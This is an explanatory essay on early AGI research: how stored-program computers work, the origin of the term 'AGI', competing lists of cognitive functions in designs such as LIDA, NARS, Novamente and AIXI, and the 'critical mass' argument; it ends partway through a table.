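# From stored-program computer to thinking machine: supporting functions, critical mass, and the dispute over architecture and scale

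## What does an ordinary computer lack that a thinking machine would need?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and solve a wide variety of problems, including new kinds it wasn't specifically programmed to solve. Narrow AI is a program for one kind of task, such as chess. Most people who set out to build AGI in the 1990s and 2000s expected it to run on digital computers, but they argued about what those computers still lacked.

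Many researchers held that a computer would think for itself only once programmers had added many supporting functions, such as memory of its own past, attention, learning and self-monitoring, and made them work together. Some also expected a "critical mass", a point at which the machine would have enough of these functions for its ability to increase suddenly. Others thought that the main shortage was computing power, or that one simple principle would be enough. To judge between these views, we need some idea of what a computer already does without these additions.

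### One instruction, step by step

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions and data in one memory, and a processor fetches the instructions and carries them out. It is also called a von Neumann machine, after the mathematician John von Neumann, under whose name an influential design circulated in 1945. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a description that outsiders can still follow. He started from a human clerk with paper and a book of rules, and replaced the clerk with three parts: a store that holds information, an executive unit that does single operations such as adding, and a control that makes sure the machine obeys its instructions in the right order.

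The store consists of numbered positions, each with room for, say, ten decimal digits. Turing's sample instruction is 6809430217. Suppose this instruction is in position 100, position 6809 holds the number 12, and position 4302 holds 30.

1. Fetch: a small counter in the control holds the position of the next instruction, here 100. The control copies the ten digits from there into a holding place, the instruction register, and moves the counter on to 101.
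2. Decode: the circuits split the digits into 6809, 4302 and 17. In this machine's code, 17 means "add the number in the first position to the number in the second, and put the result in the second".
3. Execute: the executive unit adds 12 and 30 and writes 42 into position 4302, over the old 30.

The counter now reads 101, and the cycle starts again. Some instructions change the counter. One of Turing's examples sends the machine to position 5606 to continue from there. Another sends it to position 6707 if position 4505 contains 0, and otherwise lets it carry straight on. These two kinds of instruction allow branching and repetition, since a jump backwards makes the machine repeat the same instructions until a test comes out differently. Turing compared this to a mother who wants her son to ask at the cobbler's every morning whether her shoes are ready. She can tell him each day, or she can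 pin up one notice in the hall that tells him to call there and to destroy the notice once he has the shoes.

Memory, arithmetic, branching and repetition are nearly the whole list, apart from some way of getting data in and out. The hardware can be very small. The Manchester "Baby", which ran its first program on 21 June 1948, had 32 words of memory and eight instructions, and addition was not among them, according to Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*. (It could still add, by subtracting a negative number.)

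Putting instructions in the same memory as data began largely as a convenience. Engineers set up ENIAC, an earlier electronic machine, with cables, plugs and switches, and one of its designers, J. Presper Eckert, argued in 1946 that internal storage would cut the time this took. But shared memory also lets a program do arithmetic on its own instructions, because they are stored as numbers. Adding 1,000,000 to 6809430217 gives 6810430217, an instruction to take the first number from the neighbouring position instead. Haigh and colleagues point out that programs for the 1945 design would have changed their instructions this way all the time, because it was the only way to step through a table or end a loop.

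From the first design, a computer could alter its own program, at least in this limited way, but it could not tell a good alteration from a bad one. Its other abilities have similar gaps. The memory returns whatever is stored at a given address, but no circuit selects what is worth keeping or finds a past episode because it resembles the present one. The machine branches on tests that a programmer chose. It repeats a loop until a test ends it, and if that never happens it keeps going, because nothing in the hardware detects that the loop is pointless. The supporting functions were meant to fill gaps like these.

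### Universality, and what it leaves open

However, a computer can already do anything a program can describe, and Turing explained why.

He considered machines that move in jumps from one definite state to another. His toy example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. A table with six entries (three positions times two settings of the lever) captures the wheel's behaviour completely. In symbols,

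next state = f(present state, input).

A computer can mimic the wheel by storing the six entries and repeatedly looking up the one for the present state and input, recording the new state, and setting the lamp. With a different table, the same computer mimics a different machine. Turing called computers universal for this reason. Speed and storage aside, nobody needs to build a new machine for a new computing job. With unlimited memory and time, such a machine can carry out any computable procedure, meaning one that someone could spell out as exact mechanical steps.

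(Universality and the stored program are separate ideas, though people often run them together. Haigh and colleagues found few references to Turing's theory among the people who were actually building computers in the 1940s. Nor does a universal machine have to keep its program in memory that it can rewrite: after a conversion in early 1948, ENIAC held its instructions in read-only memory.)

It follows that if thinking is a computable process, then some program for an ordinary computer thinks, given enough memory and speed. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff dispute that thinking is computable, arguing that the brain depends on quantum-gravity effects that no computer can reproduce. In *Webmind*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2001) granted that nobody could yet rule this out, but saw no solid evidence that quantum phenomena matter to cognition.

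Even if that condition holds, universality only implies that a suitable program exists. Turing guessed that a store of about 10⁹ binary digits would be enough to play his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. A store of that size can hold 2 to the power 10⁹ different contents, a number with about 300 million digits. If Turing was right, some of these are programs that play the game well, but universality does not indicate which ones. Turing expected most programs that could be loaded into a machine to do something senseless or apparently random.

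This is why Turing called the problem mainly one of programming. He worked out that at his own pace of a thousand digits a day, about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the program, roughly 10⁹ digits in all, if none of their work had to be thrown away. He wanted a quicker way, and suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Both sides of the later argument can find an early version of their view here. The missing ingredient is software, as the advocates of supporting functions said, but the software might be quite simple, with teaching to supply the rest. Turing left open how much to build into the child machine.

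Supporting functions such as attention and episodic memory are themselves programs, so adding them to a computer does not enlarge the set of things it can compute. The claim that a computer cannot think without them is most charitably read as meaning that no program lacking them will think within the memory and time available in practice. Pei Wang, who directed research at Goertzel's company, made this limit part of his definition of intelligence, which was roughly the ability to work and adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. The proof of universality assumes as much memory and time as a program needs, so it leaves out the limits that make intelligence, on Wang's definition, hard to achieve.

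### Two words with three meanings each

Much of the later dispute was about whether AI lacked the right architecture or enough scale. Participants often mixed up several senses of both words.

*Thoughts on Architecture* (Rosenbloom, 2023) defines the architecture of buildings, computers and minds as a fixed framework that allows a range of variations. In computer hardware, the set of instructions that the machine can execute is fixed, and the programs and data vary. A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories and processes within which a system perceives, learns, decides and acts, while its knowledge and skills vary. Paul Rosenbloom helped to build Soar, one of the best-known cognitive architectures. A neural network is a program that learns from examples and is made of many simple connected units. Its architecture is the pattern of units and connections, and learning changes the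 strengths of the connections.

The three kinds of architecture can be layered, because cognitive architectures and neural networks are both programs that run on hardware. Someone who says "the architecture is wrong" might therefore want different chips, a different design of mind or different wiring in a network, and can consistently want one of these and reject the other two. Rosenbloom also borrows a distinction from chip design that fits the AGI argument well. Some cognitive architectures try to get intelligence out of a few very general mechanisms, while others include a wide range of more complex ones. Someone looking for one simple principle and someone with a long list of supporting functions both have a cognitive architecture in mind, but they disagree about how much it should include.

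"Scale" can mean computing power, the amount of data or knowledge in a system, or the size of a model. For a neural network, size is the number of parameters, which are its adjustable connection strengths. A system can have more of one kind of scale without having more of the others. The company Thinking Machines focused on computing power with its Connection Machine, a massively parallel computer that Danny Hillis intended as hardware for real AI. The Cyc project focused on knowledge and tried to write down all of common sense in formal logic. Goertzel thought both had stalled because they lacked a design for a whole mind. Whether or not he was right, neither project tested the effect of model size. Turing thought the computers of 1950 were probably fast enough already, but he wanted a hundred times as much storage as he considered readily practicable.

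In today's large neural networks, all three usually grow together, since a bigger model takes more computing to train and generally gets more data. That makes it easy to credit "scale" without specifying which kind.

### The people and the name

Much of the early discussion took place on mailing lists. The Extropians, who followed Max More's philosophy, expected technology to lengthen human life and transform the human condition, and thinking machines were part of that future. Eliezer Yudkowsky started the SL4 list for people who already took very radical technological change for granted. Goertzel ran a list devoted to AGI.

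Goertzel's company, Webmind, was among the most ambitious attempts to apply the many-functions view. It began in 1997, employed 50 scientists and engineers on four continents at its peak, and collapsed in late March 2001 when funding for technology start-ups dried up. The next month Goertzel wrote that the remaining team, with funding, could finish a first version within 9 to 24 months. That did not happen, and his next system, Novamente, was still incomplete in 2006. The reasoning behind Webmind's design outlasted the company. Goertzel argued that the best way to build one aspect of mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system, so solving the pieces separately contributes less than most AI researchers supposed.

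Most AI researchers were not trying to build whole minds. Goertzel passed on a rule of thumb from Peter Voss, an entrepreneur in the same circle: 80% of people in AI do not believe in general intelligence, 80% of the rest think it is impossible or very distant, 80% of those left work on narrow projects, and 80% of the remainder have the wrong framework. Taken literally, that leaves about one researcher in 600. The percentages are partly a joke, but they show how isolated the group felt.

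Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel feared the title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel had credited Legg by 2002, while the book was still in preparation, and later told the story at more length. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, adds that he and Pennachin disliked the existing phrase "strong AI", partly because it made everyone else's work "weak AI" and partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines really have minds.

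Goertzel dates Legg's suggestion of the term to "2002 or so". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, puts it in 2001, as does *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024). *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) says Goertzel, Legg and Voss coined the term together in 2002. That account looks weaker, because Goertzel credits Legg alone even though he would gain from sharing the credit.

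Gubrud (1997) had used the phrase before any of them, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in almost any phase of "industrial or military operations". Burnell and colleagues quote the definition without the words "industrial or military", which leaves out most of Gubrud's worry, that factories and armies would no longer need people. The term in use today comes from Legg, who suggested it without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel heard of the paper only some years later.

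The definitions also differ in whether they require particular functions. Gubrud's is about what a system can replace, and he said explicitly that it need not be conscious. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" as well as the ability to solve new problems, so it makes some self-monitoring part of what AGI means. The claim that AGI needs self-monitoring is worth arguing about only if AGI is defined as the ability to learn and solve many kinds of problems, however a machine does it.

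The book appeared in 2006 with material mostly from 2002 and 2003, according to the preface of *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, a second volume that Goertzel edited with Wang. By then the group was meeting in person. The first AGI workshop took place near Washington on 20 and 21 May 2006, and the speakers listed in KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006) included Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis, Sam Adams of IBM, Hugo de Garis, Wang and Goertzel. Yudkowsky also attended. Goertzel (2007) described the workshop as probably the first large-scale collision between academic AI researchers and radical futurists, and was struck by how small the gap between them was. One panel discussed the bottlenecks on the way to AGI. Regular AGI conferences followed from 2008.

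## Which supporting functions were said to be necessary?

The researchers who held that AGI needs many functions never agreed on which ones. The shortest list had three basic requirements and a few additions, while the longest had more than 130 questions. The researchers differed most over emotion, language and the self.

### A robot finds its route blocked

Suppose a household robot carries laundry along the hallway from the bedroom to the kitchen every morning, and today a large cardboard box is in the way. The simplest ordinary program is a list of movements with one test, which makes the robot back up half a metre and try again if its bumper sensor reads 1. With this program, the robot will keep hitting the box until its battery is flat. To do better, it needs several functions that a bare computer doesn't supply.

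1. Perception. The camera delivers a few million numbers, and the program has to turn them into "large object in the hallway". The programmer must write a recogniser or train one on examples.
2. Attention. The sensors also pick up a ticking clock, a sock on the floor and a half-empty battery. The programmer can rank these in advance, but a fixed ranking covers only the kinds of event that somebody thought to rank.
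3. Episodic memory, which is memory of particular past events. Last month a delivery stood in the same place and was gone within the hour. The programmer has to record episodes and write a search that finds them by their resemblance to the present.
4. Goals. The list of movements contains no reason for going down the hallway. Unless the program represents "laundry in the kitchen" separately from the route, it has no basis for treating the living room as another way through.
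5. Prediction and choice of action. The robot could wait, push the box or go round. Comparing these takes a map of the house and an estimate of what each action would lead to.
6. Self-monitoring. If pushing has failed three times, a separate part of the program must keep count and be able to interrupt.
7. Learning. Tomorrow the robot should check the hallway before it sets out, and a week after the box has gone it should stop checking.

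A programmer could write all seven functions for this one hallway, and the result would still be narrow AI. So the example doesn't prove that a machine needs attention or episodic memory in general. The argument for general versions of these functions rests on situations nobody foresaw, where no programmer is available to write a special case.

### LIDA, one cycle at a time

Stan Franklin and his group at the University of Memphis gave one of the most detailed answers. Their cognitive architecture, LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent), grew out of IDA, a program that found new posts for US Navy sailors finishing a tour of duty. In his chapter of *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, Franklin listed modules or processes for perception, working memory, episodic memories, "consciousness", procedural memory (knowledge of how to do things), action selection, perceptual learning,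 episodic learning, deliberation, volition and non-routine problem solving.

The organising idea is the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which treats the mind as many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Groups of these processes compete, and the winning group broadcasts its content to all the others. Franklin called this content conscious in a purely functional sense and did not claim that the machine experiences anything.

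One pass from sensing to acting is a cognitive cycle. Nobody ran LIDA on a laundry robot, but its design implies roughly the following.

The cycle begins with understanding. Camera data enter sensory memory, where detectors respond to simple features such as edges and colours. The detectors pass activation to nodes in a perceptual memory, and the nodes for "box" and "hallway" become active enough to enter the workspace. There they cue two memories of events, one short-lived and one long-term, which retrieve a record of last month's delivery. Small special-purpose programs, called codelets, then combine the new percept, the remembered event and what is left of the previous moment's model into an updated model of the situation. In this model, a box, possibly a delivery, is blocking the usual route.

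That model also contains the clock, the sock and the battery, which is too much to act on at once. Other codelets scan the model, each for one kind of content, and put what they find into coalitions. The coalition with the most urgent, important or unexpected content wins the competition. If the box's coalition wins, LIDA broadcasts "box blocking route" to all its memories.

LIDA then chooses an action using procedural memory, which holds templates, each with a context, an action, an expected result, and a number for how reliably the action has produced that result. When a template's context matches the broadcast, LIDA makes a copy with the details filled in, such as "go round the box through the living room". Action selection picks one copy, and a motor routine carries it out. Meanwhile, the broadcast updates several memories, adding new items and strengthening old ones. All learning in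 LIDA depends on the broadcast, so the competition for attention determines what the robot can learn as well as what it does next. Franklin's group estimated that a human cycle takes 200 to 300 milliseconds and that cycles overlap, so five to ten happen each second.

Planning takes many cycles. Franklin borrowed a scheme from William James, who in 1890 described deciding as a contest between ideas that propose, object and support. One codelet might propose pushing the box, another object that the contents could break, and another propose the living room. A proposal that meets no further objection becomes the decision. Three safeguards keep the debate from going on forever: each proposer gets weaker every time it wins attention, a timekeeper shortens the time allowed at each restart, and a monitoring process can step in and choose. The bare computer has no such safeguards to stop it from repeating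 a pointless loop.

LIDA has no built-in drives. Feelings are meant to take their place by making some actions more likely and some events more memorable. An engineer would probably question this part of the list first. A delivery robot needs some way to rank outcomes, but it's not obvious that the ranking has to resemble an emotion.

Franklin, Strain and colleagues (2014) described the assumptions behind LIDA as tentative hypotheses and asked other AGI researchers which were essential and which were merely useful. Attention is easier to defend as necessary than most functions. Helgason argued in a doctoral dissertation that it is absolutely necessary for AGI, because every real task has a time limit and there is always more to process than time allows. He thought the designers of most existing architectures had missed this because they assumed, often without saying so, that the machine would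 have enough computing resources. Because his argument is based on the demands of the task, it would apply even to a machine with nothing else in common with people.

### Levels, essentials and questions

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) proposed five levels, stacked on top of one another, whereas LIDA's modules are arranged side by side.

- Code is the bottom level, the instructions that everything else consists of. Neurons have the corresponding place in a person.
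- Sensory modalities, such as vision, turn raw input into structured scenes. They also provide the medium for mental images, so a robot with this level could picture the hallway without looking at it.
- Concepts are reusable patterns abstracted from experience. "Blocked" applies to hallways, pipes and careers.
- Thoughts combine concepts into a structure for one occasion, much as a sentence combines words. "The box is blocking the hallway" is a thought.
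- Deliberation is a sequence of thoughts directed at explaining, predicting, planning or designing something.

Each level uses the one below as its material. Yudkowsky therefore objected to giving a program a network of labelled concepts ("box", "is a", "container") with nothing underneath. Such a network is simple enough to write on paper, and it lets a project avoid designing a memory system or a sensory modality. He also proposed four increasingly demanding tests of how well a mind's model fits the world. The model must match current sensory input, then predict future input, then support a choice between available actions, and finally allow reasoning backward from a desired result to an action that would produce it. The robot with the bumper sensor barely passes the first test, and planning a new route through the living room requires passing the fourth.

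Yudkowsky compared the parts of a mind to organs: removing a person's heart kills them rather than making them less efficient. Whether the parts of a mind depend on each other that strongly matters a great deal for the idea of a critical mass. He concluded that a project should start with a complete set of subsystems in crude form. The first working version might be an "imbecilic mind", but it would be complete and able to help with its own further development.

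Voss (2002) proposed a much shorter list in *Essentials of general intelligence*. A system needed senses, a coherent way of storing what they deliver, adaptive means of acting, and control over which data it takes in. It also had to handle patterns in time, form concepts, and learn autonomously in pursuit of goals. He regarded all of this as pattern processing, and thought abstract thought and language were elaborations of it. His company left those two for later and aimed first at roughly the level of an animal.

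This disagreement with researchers who put logic near the centre of their designs affects what to build first. Voss measured general intelligence by how well a system acquires skills. He regarded loading a machine with knowledge as largely wasted effort, since a machine with the right core would acquire the knowledge itself. He accepted that generality can weaken performance at a particular task, and argued that the chess computer Deep Blue would not have become champion if IBM had also designed it to learn languages and direct air traffic.

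The longest list was *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (Goertzel, 2002), a May 2002 questionnaire whose 27 headings ranged from knowledge representation and attention to personality and creativity. Goertzel asked how a system represents "Dracula is a vampire" alongside "there are no human vampires", how it senses its own internal state, whether it can invent new ways of sensing that state, and what determines when it forgets something. He also asked which structures the programmers had written and which they expected to emerge once the system was running.

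Goertzel did not present these as requirements, and assumed that some would be irrelevant to some designs. But when he asked for feedback, he was more interested in hearing that he had left out an important question than that one didn't apply. Revising the list in response to such feedback will mostly make it longer, regardless of what minds require.

Other lists came from outside this circle. *Integrated Cognition* (Rolfe and Haugh, 2004), a report for DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed a definition of the "ingredients" of integrated cognition. *Four Paths to AI* (Connell and Livingston) considered emotionality, self-awareness, and hierarchy and recursion. At IBM, Sam Adams led the Joshua Blue project, which took its list from child development and aimed at the abilities of a three-year-old. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey,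 2007) reported a conference talk in which Adams argued that a learner has to balance "superstition", meaning belief in false patterns, with forgetfulness. He said that any system that learns quickly will pick up false patterns and must then aggressively forget them, so that a robot that finds a box in the hallway one Tuesday doesn't avoid the hallway every Tuesday.

Nearly every list includes perception, memory, attention, learning and some form of goals. This agreement is some evidence that these functions are necessary, but it would be stronger evidence if the researchers had worked independently. Many drew on the same human psychology, and several knew each other and exchanged drafts.

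### Four designs compared

After the 2006 AGI workshop, Goertzel wrote some simple questions meant to fit any AGI design. Four people answered them for their own systems: Goertzel for Novamente, Franklin for LIDA, Pei Wang for NARS, and Alexei Samsonovich of George Mason University for a design whose basic unit is a "mental state" attributed to a self at a particular time. *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* printed the answers without modification.

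The table below compares the four designs, including parts that their authors had not yet built.

| Function | LIDA | Novamente | NARS | Samsonovich's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Feature detectors feeding a perceptual memory | A perception unit and a search for recurring patterns | Left for a later extension | An input and output buffer |
| Memory | Separate stores for percepts, events and procedures | A network for facts, small programs for skills | One store for all beliefs | Working, semantic, episodic and procedural stores |
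| Attention | Coalitions compete for a broadcast | An artificial economy values each item | Priority values divide up processing time | Activation of mental states in working memory |
| Goals | Feelings and emotions | A pool of active goals, with estimates of feasibility | Tasks, from which inference derives further tasks | A system of values |
| Choice of action | Matching templates compete | Procedures enter an active pool | Inference applied to goals and operations | Schemas applied to the current mental state |
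| Learning | Each broadcast updates several memories | Probabilistic logic and evolution of programs | Inference revises beliefs | Creation of new schemas |
| Self | Monitoring over many cycles | Expected to emerge | Expected to develop with experience | Built in from the start |

The four systems have an entry for almost every function, partly because of how they were compared. Goertzel based most of the questions on the framework Franklin had presented at the workshop, so they were mostly about how each system does what LIDA does. A function that LIDA lacked was unlikely to appear. The designers also described their own systems, and nobody ran the four on a common task.

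The sharpest disagreement in the table is about the self. Samsonovich made it a basic part of the design, but Goertzel, in *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, expected it to appear without anyone programming it. He divided Novamente's more focused thinking into two directions. Forward synthesis combines known items into new ones (this is a box, boxes can hold china, so this may hold china). Backward synthesis starts from an item and works out what could have produced it (there is a box, so perhaps there was a delivery). Goertzel conjectured that the system would form a stable model of itself as it went back and forth between the two, which would make self-awareness a result of the system's operation rather than one of the parts it needs.

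Goertzel also made an unusually bold claim about when a list of functions would be complete. He used the example of a simulated Easter egg hunt in which an agent searches for eggs, hides them, and has to model what the other players know. He proposed that doing science requires no mechanisms beyond those needed to hunt eggs in a robust, adaptive, socially and reflectively aware way. Much of the difficulty lies in meeting those qualifications, but the claim still implies that the list is finite and that a small child already has every function on it.

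### The case for one principle

Two of the best-known alternatives to a long list are Wang's NARS and Marcus Hutter's AIXI. They make opposite assumptions about resources.

NARS stands for Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. It never has enough knowledge or time, in line with Wang's definition of intelligence, so it treats no belief as certain. Each belief carries two numbers that summarise the evidence. If w is the number of relevant observations and w⁺ the number that support the belief, then

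frequency = w⁺ / w, and confidence = w / (w + 1).

The 1 is a constant that the designer can change. After ten mornings of finding the hallway clear, the robot's belief "the hallway is clear in the morning" has frequency 1 and confidence 10/11, or about 0.91. The box lowers the frequency to 10/11 but raises the confidence to 11/12, because the belief now rests on eleven observations.

NARS uses a small set of inference rules to derive new statements. From "deliveries are boxes" and "boxes are gone by noon", it deduces that deliveries are gone by noon. From "deliveries are boxes" and "deliveries are gone by noon", it infers that boxes in general are gone by noon. From "deliveries are gone by noon" and "this thing was gone by noon", it infers that this thing was a delivery. The last two conclusions get low confidence, which later evidence can raise.

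NARS handles attention and forgetting without a separate module for either. It gives every task and belief a priority, spends more processing time on high-priority items, and drops low-priority ones when memory fills up. Learning, attention and memory are all aspects of this one process. NARS is therefore fairly good support for the idea that these functions don't each need their own module, but poor support for the idea that a mind can do without them.

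AIXI takes the single principle much further. Hutter, a computer scientist, built on Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A program of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves it. Simple explanations therefore count for more, but no computable explanation is ruled out. AIXI applies this to action. It treats each program q as a possible world and scores each plan for acting:

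score of a plan = sum over q of 2^(−length of q) × (reward the plan earns in world q),

where the sum includes only those programs that reproduce everything the agent has observed so far. A plan here specifies what to do after each possible observation. AIXI takes the first step of the plan with the highest score, observes the result, and calculates again.

The definition of AIXI fits in a few lines and includes neither attention nor emotion. A robot running it would weigh every program in which the box stays, goes or contains china, and choose the response that is best on average. It would never have to forget anything or decide what to look at, because the definition places no limit on memory or computing. Nobody can build it for the same reason, since no computer can evaluate the full sum over programs, even in principle. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*,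 described work of this kind as a meaningful formal statement of the ultimate goal, but not a practical approach to engineering.

The time needed to approximate it is easy to estimate. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, considered a search that tries all programs side by side and gives each a share of the time equal to its weight. If the right program is only 400 bits long, the length of 50 characters of ordinary text, its share is 1 part in 2^400. Finding it therefore takes about 2^400 times as long as running it, and 2^400 is a number with 121 digits.

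Özkural sympathised with the single principle. He believed Solomonoff had in effect found the axioms of AI, which he listed as a universal computer, the ability to learn any solution that the computer can express, probabilistic prediction, and a preference for simple explanations. He added a fifth, that the system must use its past experience to speed up later learning, because search takes so much computation. He tested this on six simple problems in which a program had to work out a mathematical function from examples. The program took 7,150 seconds when it started afresh on each problem and 245 seconds, about 29 times less, when it could reuse pieces of its earlier solutions. On one problem, finding the fourth power of a number, it reused its procedure for squaring and finished 272 times faster.

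A form of memory therefore became necessary again once computing time was taken into account. Özkural also proposed an optional axiom, cognitive architecture, meaning an arrangement that makes self-improvement feasible in practice. He left open whether AGI needs one.

### Physics envy and the reply to it

Yudkowsky thought the search for one principle was the main reason for AI's earlier failures, and called it physics envy. Physicists succeed by finding a simple law beneath complicated events. In AI, he pointed out, everyone already knows that the bottom layer is ones and zeros, and the work lies in arranging them. Someone who knows that a bicycle is made of atoms still doesn't know which atoms to use or where to put them. The same argument applies equally to Turing's proof of universality and to AIXI.

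Yudkowsky drew some evidence from the field's response to EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and 1980s. It revised its own rules of thumb and got impressive, if disputed, results. Other programmers could have borrowed the technique as a tool, but hardly anyone did, and apparently Lenat did not reuse it in his own later project, Cyc. Yudkowsky thought this was because researchers had treated EURISKO as a failed theory of intelligence. He acknowledged that the source code may also have been unavailable and the design too complicated to copy quickly.

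Physics envy explains well why researchers oversold their ideas, but it is a weaker argument that no simple principle exists. Although fifty years of failed candidates are a reason to doubt the next one, computers were small throughout that time, and the long lists of supporting functions had not produced a thinking machine either.

One objection to the whole practice of listing functions is that a long list may only describe human minds, which evolution built out of what was available. Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He wrote that people may think in mental images partly because the brain already had a visual system that was easy to reuse, so it wasn't absurd for early researchers to attempt intelligence without senses. He also recognized that the failure of those attempts doesn't show that senses are necessary, because the researchers had tried it without legs as well.

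He answered that people are bad at telling which human features are dispensable. For example, some evidence from brain injuries suggested that the tissue used for face recognition also supports fine visual expertise of every kind, so a designer who cut face recognition because it seemed dispensable might lose a more general ability. He allowed designers to tidy up the human plan, provided that they first worked out what each part does and put something in its place.

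This suggests a way to check the items on the list one at a time, but it doesn't settle which ones belong there. Selecting among inputs passes easily, because any machine with more data than it has time to process must do it. Özkural's numbers support including some way of reusing experience. Human-like emotion and a built-in self don't pass yet, because the case for them rests mostly on the fact that people have them. Even if a function passes, engineers may not need to build it as a separate component, since it might be a by-product of another process, as attention is in NARS, or a result of training.

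Nick Cassimatis, a cognitive scientist, took a position between the two camps in *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*. He hypothesised that existing algorithms have most of the characteristics of human-level intelligence between them, but that no single algorithm has them all, so reaching human-level intelligence requires adaptive hybrids. His "attention machines" broke each algorithm into a sequence of brief fixations, all using one common set of operations, so that a logical method could take over partway through a problem when a statistical one got stuck.

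Consistent with his reasoning at Webmind, Goertzel thought that plans to connect the best components from several independent teams were unlikely to succeed. Cassimatis's common operations were one attempt to make separately developed methods work together. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later book on the foundations of AGI, Wang and Goertzel acknowledged that the field had no single accepted theory and that partial solutions were hard to combine into a coherent system.

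### What was built

IDA was the most useful program in this family and the least general. It exchanged emails with sailors and matched them to jobs, and the Navy accepted it after former personnel staff tested it. Franklin's team had written IDA's knowledge by hand.

LIDA was supposed to add learning, but progress was slow. By 2014 the group had software for most of the memory modules and for the basic cycle, and had used it to build four small agents that reproduced the results of psychological experiments. One agent pressed a button when a green light appeared, and its reaction times could be compared with people's. These agents tested LIDA as a model of human cognition, which was one of its purposes, but gave little evidence of whether it could become generally intelligent. Most of the learning and all of the machinery for emotions still existed only as a design. The group's publication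 list, *Papers*, includes work in 2018 on learning the meaning of monkeys' alarm calls, and theoretical papers on motivation and the self well into the 2020s.

Wang was extending NARS in stages, each with its own formal model, and it was still unfinished in 2006. In a solid result about one component, Samsonovich and a colleague showed that a computer could arrange words on a map of human values using only dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms. The main dimensions were much the same in English and French. Bailey said Joshua Blue could learn about itself and its virtual world, but gave no measure of how close it came to a three-year-old. Voss had a working prototype in 2002 but kept some of the algorithms secret, so outsiders couldn't check which of his essentials it had. In 2007 he told the same conference that AIs would almost certainly arrive in less than ten years, and quite likely in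 less than five.

Novamente is the most instructive case because its rationale was that the functions must work together. By 2006 it was controlling a simulated humanoid in a virtual world, where its trainers taught it to play fetch and tag, find objects and recognise them by name. But in the fetch experiment reported in *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, the researchers used only the probabilistic logic and a simple search for patterns in perception. They left out program evolution and the attention economy so that they could study the logic on its own. This was sensible, but it meant that the experiment did not test whether the functions achieved more together than separately.

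The obvious way to test whether a function is necessary is to take a system that has everything on the list, remove that function, and measure what the system can no longer do. None of these groups had a complete system to start from, and they had no agreed way of measuring partial success. Adams, Arel and colleagues, including Goertzel and Samsonovich, judged in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) that the lack of a common framework for comparing their systems was the greatest obstacle to progress.

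## Why would the functions produce a tipping point?

LIDA, NARS and Novamente were unfinished and did little that would impress an outsider. Their designs may have been wrong, but Goertzel preferred the explanation that an incomplete mind does very little, however good its parts are, and that its ability would rise sharply once the last few parts were in place.

Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

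1. An ordinary computer runs whatever program it has, and the hardware supplies none of the supporting functions.
2. General intelligence requires many of these functions.
3. The functions are complementary, meaning that they are worth much more together than separately, so that lacking one can disable the whole.
4. Programmers add the functions one or a few at a time.
5. Therefore a machine with most of the functions will do little more than an ordinary program, and adding the last few will suddenly make it far more capable.

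Some versions of the argument call the ordinary computer a von Neumann machine, but that wording isn't specific to any one writer. The argument's steps mostly appear separately, in papers and mailing-list posts.

The conclusion doesn't follow from premise 2 alone. Every key on a piano is necessary in the sense that a complete piano has 88, but a piano with 80 still plays most tunes, and adding the last key makes little difference. A bicycle chain has about a hundred links, and it drives nothing if one is missing. The need for many functions implies a tipping point only if a mind is like the chain, which is what premise 3 adds.

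Premise 4 also matters more than it seems. Early versions of an attention mechanism usually work badly, and later ones work better. If the last function takes five years to go from bad to good, the machine's ability will probably rise over the same period.

Even if all four premises hold, they only get us a single jump, from a machine that doesn't work to one that does. "Critical mass" usually suggests something more, a process that keeps itself going. People have used the phrase for at least three claims:

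- Interdependence: the parts work only together.
- Self-sustaining learning: what the machine learns prompts it to learn more, without further help.
- Self-improvement: the machine redesigns itself, and the new design is better at redesigning.

One of these claims can be true without the others, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the rest. The parts of a car engine depend on one another, but the engine never learns anything. Scientists keep learning from one another's results, although nobody has redesigned their brains.

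### Ten functions that all have to work

Suppose a task uses ten functions, each of which works with probability p, independently of the others. If all ten are indispensable, the machine succeeds with probability p¹⁰. If each working function instead adds a tenth of the score, the average score is p.

| How often each function works | Success if all ten are indispensable | Average score if benefits add |
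|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 11% | 80% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% |

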